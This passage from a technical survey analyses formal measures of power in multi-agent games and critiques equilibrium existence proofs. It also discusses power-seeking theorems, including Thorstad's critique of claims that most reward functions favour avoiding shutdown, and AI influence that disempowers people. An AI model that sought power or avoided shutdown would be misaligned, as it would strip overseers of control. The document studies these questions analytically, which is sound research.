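These existence results are for a fixed starting distribution. Barakat and colleagues also claim that there is always a Markov perfect equilibrium, a profile that is an equilibrium from every starting state. This is true for ordinary rewards but can fail for other concave utilities, as the room L example shows with a single agent. If the agent starts in the second state, its share of time in room L is 0.9q, so the only optimal q is 0.225. From the first state it needs pq = 1/4, which is impossible with q = 0.225 because p can't exceed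 1. No policy is therefore optimal from both states. Their argument assumes that an equilibrium for one starting distribution covering all states is an equilibrium for every other such distribution, but with a curved utility the best policy can depend on the starting distribution.

### The power-regularising equilibrium

Li and Dennis define a power-regularising equilibrium as one in which each agent's policy is optimal for its power-penalised objective from every state, given the others' policies. They state that every finite game has such an equilibrium for any λ. Their theorem is not a special case of the results on convex Markov games, because one-step adversarial power depends on what would happen after an action that a teammate may never take, and an occupancy measure records only what happens in normal play.

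Their proof uses an adversarial version of the game, played over T steps. With probability p, an adversary takes over one teammate for a single step, picked uniformly at random from the T steps, and does as much harm as possible to a chosen agent. Li and Dennis say that when p = λ, an agent's expected task utility in this game equals its power-regularised utility in the original game.

The weights do not match when T is above 1. The adversary acts at any particular step with probability p/T, and acting at step t costs the agent the teammate's power at that step. The expected utility is therefore

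V − (p/T) × (expected total of power over the T steps),

without discounting. This corresponds to λ = p/T, so p must be λT. Li and Dennis use a probability of λ/T at each step in their proof, although the theorem gives the weight as λ. The difference matters because p can't be above 1, so the adversarial game can represent only values of λ up to 1/T. Their kitchen runs lasted 105 steps, which gives a limit of about 0.0095. They used λ = 0.25 in the main experiment, which would require a "probability" of about 26. In the explosion experiment, λ was 0.0001 and p would be about 0.01, which is within the limit.

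This part of the argument can be repaired without an adversary. At a single state, with all later behaviour fixed, an agent's task utility is linear in its own action probabilities. The worst case over a teammate's actions is a minimum of linear functions, which is concave. The penalised objective is therefore concave in the agent's choice at that state for every λ ≥ 0, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium for that one choice. One can then work backwards through the game from its final states.

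This procedure yields a profile in which no agent, judging from any given state, can gain by changing its behaviour in that state alone. Li and Dennis also work backwards and obtain an equilibrium of this weaker kind, but they conclude that each policy is the best of all policies from every state. That would follow for ordinary rewards, because an agent that can't gain by changing its behaviour in any single state can't gain by changing it in several. With the power penalty this fails, because the standard by which an agent judges its response to a teammate's deviation changes once the deviation has occurred.

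The following counterexample is not in their paper. Let λ = 1/2. In the first step, only agent j has a choice. It can end the game, which gives both agents 3, or continue to the Attack-Defense game, where X is productive but exposed and Y is safe.

Agent j ends the game because 3 is more than it can get by continuing, after the penalty. If the Attack-Defense game did begin, each agent would prefer Y in that state, because Y is worth 2 with no exposure and X is worth at most 3 − 3/2 = 1.5.

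From the start, agent i ranks its own plans for the Attack-Defense game the other way round.

| Agent i's plan for the Attack-Defense game | Value from the first step | Value once the Attack-Defense game begins |
|---|---|---|
| Play X | 3 − ½ × (3 − 3) = 3 | 3 − ½ × 3 = 1.5 |
| Play Y | 3 − ½ × (3 − 2) = 2.5 | 2 |

In the first step, agent j's power over agent i is the loss that agent j would cause by continuing. If agent i plans to play X, it still expects to get 3, because the definition assumes that agent j then returns to its usual policy and doesn't attack. If agent i plans to play Y, it expects only 2, so agent j's deviation is more harmful. But once the Attack-Defense game begins, the penalty applies again, and agent i prefers to protect itself against another deviation.

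No policy for agent i is optimal from both states, so this game has no power-regularising equilibrium. The same conflict occurs for every λ above 1/3. This includes λ between 1/3 and 1/2, where p = 2λ is still below 1, so the mismatch in the weights does not cause the conflict.

The weaker equilibrium does exist here. In this equilibrium, agent j ends the game, and both agents would play Y if it continued. Agent i's value from the start is 2.5, although it could get 3 if it could commit to X.

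The conflict arises because Li and Dennis apply the penalty anew in every state, so the plan an agent prefers at the start can differ from the one it prefers later. The weaker equilibrium may be a reasonable solution, since it treats the agent at each step as unable to commit to its later choices. But it does not balance task reward and power as well as possible from every state, which is the property that gives the power-regularising equilibrium its name.

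### When human and robot policies depend on each other

Heitzig and Potham let their robot maximise only softly, so its policy need not be a best response. They therefore replace equilibrium with a consistent solution to a set of equations for people's expected success, people's policies, the robot's policy and everyone's power.

If the game never returns to an earlier state, it has exactly one solution, which can be computed by working backwards from the end. In each state, one uses the values from later states to compute people's action probabilities, then the robot's, then people's capabilities and power. The robot's probabilities depend only on where its actions lead, although its behaviour also affects people's power in the current state. The robot therefore never has to find the best mixture of its own actions, which is the requirement that caused the problem for the two AIs in the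 payoff example of Ropke and colleagues.

In a game with loops, the value of a state can depend on itself. Heitzig and Potham showed in 2025 that the equations for human behaviour still have a solution. The equations define a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set of values and probabilities to itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. The function is continuous because a person's action probabilities change gradually with the estimated value of each action, whereas a perfectly rational person could switch abruptly between two actions of nearly equal value.

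There may be more than one solution. In an ordinary discounted decision problem, raising the value of later states raises the value of the present state by less, so repeated calculations converge to a single answer. This can fail when people make mistakes. Suppose a person chooses between an action worth x and one worth 0. If x rises, the person benefits directly and also chooses the better action more often. With βₕ = 3 and x = 0.8, raising x by 0.01 raises the person's average result by about 0.011, which is still more than 0.01 after discounting by 0.99. Heitzig and Potham find that uniqueness is guaranteed only if βₕ is small enough, meaning that people's choices respond weakly to differences in value.

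The equations for the robot and for people's power also raise some quantities, including a person's effective number of goals, to negative powers, which are undefined at zero. These quantities must therefore be positive. Brouwer's theorem requires a closed set, and the set of positive values is not closed, because it contains numbers arbitrarily close to zero but not zero itself. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a small constant ε to these quantities, after which the theorem applies and a solution exists.

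This repair also limits how much weight the robot gives to someone with no power, so the choice of ε affects whom the robot helps. With ξ = 1, each person contributes 1 divided by their effective number of goals to the sum that the robot tries to keep low. After the repair, someone with no attainable goal contributes 1/ε. If ε is 0.001, this person counts as much as about a thousand people who each have one attainable goal, and if ε is 0.000001, as much as about a million.

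To choose among several solutions, Heitzig and Potham suggest raising βᵣ and βₕ gradually from low values and following the solution as it changes, as game theorists do for models of players who make mistakes. When βᵣ is 0, the robot acts at random whatever the consequences, and its part of the equations has a single solution. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that this procedure leads to a unique "principal" solution, but have not proved it. They are also unsure whether the robot's learning method will converge in general, because the robot and the people affect each other's values.

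In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham avoid these problems by assuming that the game has no loops. Making the time part of the state removes loops from any game of fixed length. But a game with 10 positions and 1,000 steps then has about 10,000 states, and the results may depend on when the game ends. One of their examples does contain a loop, since the robot asks its questions again when a person's answers disagree. The solution there is still unique because a single linear equation determines the person's capability.

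### Fixing human behaviour in advance

Both versions fix human behaviour before computing the robot's policy, which avoids a choice among equilibria between people and the robot. In a game with loops, either stage may still have several solutions.

In the gate game with a shared reward for room 4, let agent 1 be a person and agent 2 an AI that maximises the person's power. Under the worst-case assumption of the 2025 model, the person names a room at random. The AI opens the gate, and the person reaches room 4 with probability 1/4. This is the only value the calculation gives, and it differs from both equilibrium values, 0 and 1.

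The answer is also unrealistic if the person knows that the robot is there to help, because they would then expect an open gate and name room 4. The 2026 version allows people to learn from what the robot has done, provided that the state records it, so a person who had often seen the gate open could start to name room 4. Heitzig and Potham explicitly do not assume that people respond to the robot's policy itself, which people can't observe. A modeller could include a correct guess about the robot in the human policy, but the guess would not change if the robot's policy did.

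This creates a difficulty when people adapt to a robot in use. Suppose engineers fit a model of human behaviour, compute the robot's policy and release the robot. People then change their habits, so the engineers refit the model and compute a new policy. If this process settles down, human habits and the robot's policy are in a kind of equilibrium, and there may be several such equilibria. Fixing human behaviour in advance gives each calculation a definite input, but the data used to fit the model can still depend on which equilibrium people and the robot reach. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a version of this problem when they warn that the robot's world model will sometimes have to make predictions that influence what they predict. They suggest using the model to predict what would happen if nobody acted on its predictions, but they leave the details to other work.

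## Whether power can be compared across policies and agents

A power term can be a poor basis for comparisons even if it has exactly one finite value in every state and the game has an equilibrium. The table lists each measure's values in the gate game. Profile A gives agent 1 four rooms with a 15% chance that the gate is shut, and profile B gives it three rooms for certain.

| Measure | Gate always open | Profile A | Profile B | Gate always shut | Higher of A and B |
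|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.8 | 0.755 | 0.75 | 0.5 | A |
| Goal-attainment power (bits) | 2 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0 | A |
| Empowerment (bits) | 2 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 0 | B |
| Rooms agent 1 is sure it can reach | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | B |
| Agent 1's guaranteed value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| Agent 2's one-step adversarial power over agent 1 | 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.25 | 0 | A |

Goal-attainment power uses ζ = 2 with the four rooms as goals. POWER, guaranteed value and adversarial power are averages over independent uniform rewards.

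No measure puts A or B above an open gate or below a shut one. The measures differ only in how they rank A against B, because A offers more rooms, B offers more certainty, and each measure weighs these differently. The benefit of the fourth room is exactly offset when the chance of a shut gate is about 12% for empowerment, 17% for POWER and 18% for goal-attainment power. Guaranteed value is the value of room 1 in every column, since agent 2 could shut the gate whatever it usually does.

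### An order that needs no weighting of goals

Some situations can be compared without an exchange rate, as Tarsney does in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* for an agent that faces a finite tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. One situation gives at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery that the other does.

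In the gate game, agent 1 can bring about the following lotteries over rooms:

- with the gate always open, every lottery;
- under A, every lottery that gives room 1 a probability of at least 0.15;
- under B, every lottery that gives room 4 a probability of 0;
- with the gate always shut, only room 1 for certain.

An open gate therefore gives more power than A or B, and A and B each give more than a shut gate. Absolute power, Tarsney's term for the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at the top of this order. But A and B are incomparable, because only A offers an 85% chance of room 4 and only B offers room 2 for certain.

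Adam Oberman uses a similar order in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* for problems without a fixed end, replacing lotteries with the occupancy measures used for convex Markov games. State x gives at least as much power as state x′ if every occupancy measure that the agent can produce from x′ is also possible from x. Equivalently, the agent's best value from x is at least as high as from x′ for every utility function. If an occupancy measure were possible only from x′, some utility function would favour it over every occupancy measure possible from x.

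Taken literally, this definition never ranks two different states. Suppose utility is 1 in x′ and 0 everywhere else. An agent in x′ collects 1 immediately, while an agent in x must first get to x′, so it receives at most γ times as much in total. Swapping x and x′ gives the opposite result, so neither state is at least as powerful as the other. Counting utility only from the next step onwards would solve this, just as POWER leaves out the current state's reward. The hub would then rank above each of its permanent rooms. Oberman's main results are unaffected because they compare different degrees of AI influence on a person in the same state.

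Ranking A against B with a number requires something that the inclusion order does not contain. Oberman points out that measures that never fall when the set of possible futures grows can disagree only about incomparable pairs. POWER and empowerment are such measures. Goal-attainment power is too if people pursue their goals perfectly, but not for the error-prone people in Heitzig and Potham's model. With βₕ = 3 and ζ = 2, increasing a person's menu from 19 options to 40 lowers their effective number of goals from 5.3 to 4.6. By the inclusion order, the person has gained power, because they could ignore the 21 extra options.

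Tarsney also asks which of two situations an agent is more likely to choose if nobody knows its goals. He models the unknown goals as a random utility function, drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Such an agent is more likely to choose the situation with a strictly larger set of lotteries. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

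However, no complete ranking can predict choices in this way. Tarsney's proof uses a pair of situations that with four outcomes look like this:

- In one, the agent eliminates an outcome of its choice, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/3.
- In the other, the agent raises an outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, and each of the others has a probability of 1/6.

An agent that likes all outcomes except one prefers to eliminate that outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which choice is more likely depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, and treating all outcomes alike does not determine this.

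For profiles A and B, by contrast, neither set of lotteries fits inside the other, even after relabeling the rooms, but we can still tell which profile a random agent is more likely to prefer. It prefers A only if room 4 has a higher reward than every other room, and even then not always. It prefers B whenever room 2 or room 3 has a higher reward than every other room. Since the distribution is symmetric across rooms, the agent is at least twice as likely to prefer B as to prefer A.

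POWER with uniform rewards is nevertheless higher in A, because the agents that prefer A gain more from being there than the others lose. An agent that wants only room 4 gains 0.85 from being in A, while one that wants only room 2 loses 0.15. One situation can therefore have more POWER than another even though most agents would rather be in the other.

### How much the distribution over goals decides

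POWER can rank A and B either way, depending on the distribution of rewards. All three distributions below treat the four rooms alike.

| How the rooms' rewards are drawn | POWER under A | POWER under B |
|---|---|---|
| Independently and uniformly from 0 to 1 | 0.755 | 0.75 |
| One room, chosen at random, pays 1 and the rest pay 0 | 0.8875 | 0.75 |
| One room, chosen at random, pays 0 and the rest pay 1 | 0.9625 | 1 |

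A person should worry most about losing access to a room if they can accept only one, and about ending up in the wrong room by chance if they can accept any of three.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to the use of "most reward functions" in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, who count the ways of reassigning rewards to states. Thorstad argues that this count is irrelevant if it concerns what a particular agent will do, because the agent's own distribution over rewards already includes its uncertainty. If the count concerns which agents people might build, Thorstad argues that it assumes, without the argument needed, that designers could easily end up with a reassigned reward function.

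Thorstad describes an agent that can help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. Most ways of reassigning moral value among these four acts would make something other than helping the best choice, but that is no reason to expect an agent with moderately good values to harm her.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent may not pursue something even if it would help with many of its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A distribution that draws each state's reward independently cannot represent this well. Under such a distribution, the reward for being rich after a robbery is unrelated to the reward for being rich after honest work, and either is equally likely to be higher.

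One possible reply in defence of POWER is that the distribution matters less than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures available in one state include those available in another, possibly after relabelling, then for every starting distribution at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the state with more options as favour the other. This reply works for pairs like the open and shut gates, but A and B do not meet the theorem's condition.

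Defenders can also point out that Thorstad objects to predictions about what AI systems will do. When POWER is a term in an objective, the distribution is a choice about which goals to keep within someone's reach. A designer who wants an AI to preserve people's options could estimate the distribution from what people want. This answers the objection, but the designer then has to defend the choice, and the AI could fail to preserve the options that someone with unusual goals needs.

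Finally, the alternatives that avoid a distribution over rewards still require a choice about how much each possibility counts. Goal-attainment power gives every goal on its list the same weight and also needs a value for ζ. Empowerment has no goals, but it counts every distinguishable outcome as worth reaching.

### How finely the states are described

Thorstad's "Dreamland problem" shows that what most reward functions favour can depend on how states are described. Turner and colleagues' results imply that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave the network, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same results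 imply that most reward functions favour going there.

Thorstad argues that either response to this has a drawback. One response is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. But then we cannot predict what the agent will do by counting states, as the original argument about shutdown did. The other is to accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case designers could make them harmless by telling them about it.

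The gate game has the same sensitivity. Suppose room 2 has two chairs, agent 1 can name either, and the model treats them as separate states with independent rewards. Or suppose room 4 has the two chairs instead.

| Description | POWER (A / B) | Goal-attainment power (A / B) | Empowerment (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.755 / 0.75 | 1.66 / 1.58 | 1.50 / 1.58 |
| Two chairs in room 2 | 0.783 / 0.8 | 1.96 / 2 | 1.78 / 2 |
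| Two chairs in room 4 | 0.783 / 0.75 | 1.96 / 1.58 | 1.78 / 1.58 |

With two chairs in room 2, all three measures rank B higher, and with two chairs in room 4, they all rank A higher. The choice of chair is real in both cases, but the modeller has to decide whether it matters because none of the measures can determine that.

Turner and colleagues can reply that POWER does not require independent rewards. If nobody cares which chair they sit in, the distribution can give both chairs the same reward, and POWER returns to its original values of 0.755 and 0.75. This is a good reply for POWER as a measure, but it doesn't save the argument from counting reward functions, because most ways of reassigning rewards to states would give the two chairs different rewards again. It also requires the modeller to know which differences matter, so POWER still depends on how the modeller describes the situation,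 now through the choice of reward distribution instead of the choice of states.

Even the inclusion order depends on the description. In Oberman's version, utility can depend on actions as well as states. Agent 1 may want to name room 2 and end up in room 1, which is possible only if the gate is shut. An open gate therefore ranks above a shut one only if we assume that agent 1 cares about where it ends up and not about which room it names.

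### What a person can guarantee

Oberman avoids a distribution over rewards by measuring what a person can secure by their own standards, whatever an AI does. His AI can only send messages. In each round the person follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise acts on their own plan. For a utility function u, the person's guaranteed value in state x is

W(x, ε) = max over the person's policies of the min over the AI's messages of the expected discounted utility.

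He sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting.

1. It must not depend on a distribution over reward functions.
2. It must measure the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes already are.
3. The AI's power must be zero if its messages have no effect, and must equal that of an AI acting directly if the person always complies.
4. Subtracting one value from another must give a single number for how much the person has lost.

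Oberman rejects POWER because it fails the first two conditions, empowerment because a loss measured in bits does not show what the person can still attain by their own standards, and the inclusion order because it leaves too many pairs unranked. He still uses the inclusion order for one of his main results: if the AI's messages can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, raising ε never increases the person's guaranteed value under any utility function.

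The person's loss is also at most ε/(1 − γ)² when rewards are between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an AI that controls 5% of the person's actions (ε = 0.05) could reduce their total discounted reward by up to 5, out of a maximum of 10, because one bad action can lower the reward at every later step.

The measure probably does not meet the second condition. Comparing guaranteed values for every utility function might separate control from luck, but Oberman uses only the person's original utility function to get a single number. A person with no choices then has a high guaranteed value if nothing bad can happen to them.

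In one of Oberman's own examples, the person has only one available action, "carry on", while the AI gradually moves the world from a good state to a bad one. The index counts this as disempowerment, although the person never had any control to lose. The change should count in a measure of harm but not in a measure of the person's ability to steer outcomes.

Assuming the worst has other drawbacks. Suppose a person can do a hard task worth 1 or an easy one worth 0, and would always do the hard one if left alone. An AI with influence ε always recommends the hard task. The person gets 1 in every round, but their guaranteed value is only 1 − ε per round, because the AI could start recommending the easy task. Oberman accepts this result, following the republican idea that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does. His overall index adds a credit for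 help actually received, so it shows no net loss in this example.

The worst-case assumption can remove the incentive to help for an AI that is supposed to increase people's power. If agent 2 in the gate game maximised agent 1's guaranteed value, it would have no reason to open the gate, because its behaviour would not affect that value. It could raise the value only by giving up its ability to shut the gate, which the original game does not allow.

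The guarantee may also understate what people can achieve. In Oberman's model, people either obey a message or ignore it. A driver told to turn left cannot infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. People who could learn from messages in this way could guarantee themselves at least as much. Oberman leaves open whether their guarantee would also fall steadily as ε rises.

Logicians use a similar worst-case notion. In coalition logic, a formal language for describing what groups of players can achieve, a group has the power to bring about a set of outcomes if its members have actions that keep the result within that set whatever everyone else does. In the gate game:

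- agent 1 alone can force the result to be room 1, or to be one of two rooms, such as room 1 or room 4;
- agent 2 alone can force the result to be room 1, or to be one of rooms 1 to 3;
- together, they can force any single room.

These powers depend only on the rules, so they are the same under A and B. They also show that the two agents can force room 4 together although neither can do it alone, which adding up individual scores would miss.

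Unlike this notion, guaranteed value allows averages. In matching pennies, neither player can force a win or a draw by choosing a single action, but a player who shows heads with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected reward of 0.

### From attaining goals to revealing them

Measures can also be compared with each other in a single situation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect goal-attainment power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the number of bits that an observer who sees what happens learns, on average, about which goal a person was pursuing. They prove that

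floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment,

where the floor is an increasing function of goal-attainment power. The argument has three steps.

1. Suppose the person is equally likely to have any of N goals, and no course of events satisfies two of them. An observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. The guess is right with a probability of at least 2^I/N, where I is the person's goal-attainment power in bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says how much the observer must have learned to make so few errors. If e = 1 − 2^I/N, the floor is log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), or zero if e is above (N − 1)/N.
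2. The person's goal affects what happens only through their actions. Events therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the information that passes from the actions to the events, which is the directed information described in the section on empowerment.
3. Empowerment is the maximum of this information over all possible behaviour, so the person's actual behaviour can't exceed it.

In the gate game, suppose that agent 1 is equally likely to want any of the four rooms and names the one it wants.

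| Quantity, in bits | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from goal-attainment power (ζ = 2) | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Goal revelation | 1.498 | 1.500 |
| Empowerment | 1.498 | 1.585 |

The inequalities hold in each column, but the floor is higher under A and empowerment is higher under B. The inequalities limit how far apart the quantities can be in one situation, but the quantities can still rank two situations differently by power.

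Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give two examples in which a quantity further along the chain is high and an earlier one is zero. In one, a person has four goals and three steps, and an assistant chooses what the person can control. If it gives them seven switches unrelated to their goals, they can flip one switch or do nothing at each step. They then have 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment, but can't attain any of their goals. If the assistant instead lets them attain whichever goal they want, at whichever step they choose, their empowerment is only 3.70 bits, as in the three-step hub example. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore offers the useless switches, and its preference for them grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

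In the other example, a person pursues one of two goals and attains it 90% of the time, and an observer can recognise when the attempt fails. If someone swaps the wiring so that pursuing one goal produces the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits about what the person wanted, so an assistant that maximised goal revelation would rate the two wirings equally. But the person now never attains their goal, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

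This example depends on the person continuing to act as they did before the swap. A person who noticed the swap would press the other button and again succeed 90% of the time. The swap destroys goal-attainment power only as long as the human model includes the mistake, whereas the board of switches would be useless to anyone with those goals.

To compare the measures in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions that led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome was a possible goal. They calculated goal-attainment power with ζ = 1. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, and the floor was 0.274 bits.

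The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the same state had the highest goal revelation and the highest floor in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would agree on the top state out of 50 only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it. When the top states differed, they usually still ranked close together. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment.

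Empowerment and the floor, the two ends of the chain, agreed less. Their rank correlation was 0.58, so they ordered about 79% of pairs of states the same way. The simulations also favoured agreement, because they contained no useless switches or swapped wires. Agreement between neighbouring quantities in the chain fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, so it might be even lower in realistic environments.

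All of this relies on a model of what people would do if they had other goals, and that can't be observed in records of real behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound on goal revelation from how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals an average interaction satisfies, both of which can be measured from records. With four goals, a 90% success rate and one goal satisfied per interaction, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits.

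This measure could help compare people's situations before and after a change in an AI system, if we know which goal each person was pursuing. But it isn't enough on its own, because people who always ended up with a goal they did not want would still score at least 0.42 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it for monitoring but warn against rewarding a system for it, since that would corrupt the measurement.

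### Comparing one agent with another

Comparing two agents' POWER requires a common unit. POWER is measured in units of reward, so multiplying all of one agent's possible rewards by ten multiplies its POWER by ten without changing anything it would do. One can put every agent's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, but this assumes that getting the best outcome instead of the worst matters equally to all of them.

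Measures in bits avoid this problem, but they depend on the goals on each agent's list. Suppose agent 2 always opens the gate and agent 1 always names room 4. Agent 1 could reach any of the four rooms, and agent 2 could send agent 1 to room 4 or room 1.

| Goals on the lists | Agent 1's goal-attainment power | Agent 2's goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| The four rooms, for both agents | 2 bits | 1 bit |
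| The rooms for agent 1; the rooms and the three gate positions for agent 2 | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| The rooms and the three gate positions, for both agents | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

Depending on which goals are on each agent's list, either agent can score higher or they can tie, even though nobody behaves differently. Giving both agents the same list seems fairest, but agent 1 then gets credit for "the gate is open", which is certain to happen and outside its control. This is because the measure counts a goal as attainable even when it would happen anyway.

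Oberman measures the person's power as guaranteed value and the AI's as the greatest change it could make to the shares of time spent on different states and actions, so the two are not on the same scale. As ε rises, the AI's power never falls and the person's never rises, but subtracting one from the other doesn't show who has more. He chose different measures because the ability to wreck things should count as power when assessing a threat, but not when assessing what a person can still achieve. His measure of the AI's power also gives the same score to a trivial change and a catastrophic one if they are equally likely.

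Whether a gain in one agent's power reduces another's also depends on the definition. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any suggestion. Given how the others would behave, each friend could bring about any order, so they all have absolute power at once. This is impossible in coalition logic, because if one person can force the order to include mushrooms, nobody else can force it not to. Measures that take other people's policies as given can therefore increase for everyone at once, although the gains might disappear if two people wanted different things.

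Heitzig and Potham not only compare people's power but also combine it in one formula, which is their robot's objective. With ξ = 1, the robot tries to keep down the sum of 1 divided by each person's effective number of goals. The formula is symmetric, so exchanging two people's power leaves the total unchanged. It also relies on the assumption that a bit of power means the same for everyone. The axioms for individual power can't establish this, because they concern one person at a time, with that person's list of goals already given.

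The list of goals then affects whom the robot helps. Suppose two people can each choose between two goals, so each contributes 1/2 to the sum. If the modeller describes one person's goals twice as finely, that person has four goals and contributes 1/4, although their life is the same. Doubling that person's options would now reduce the sum by 1/8, while doubling the other person's would reduce it by 1/4. The robot would therefore help the person whose goals the modeller described in less detail.
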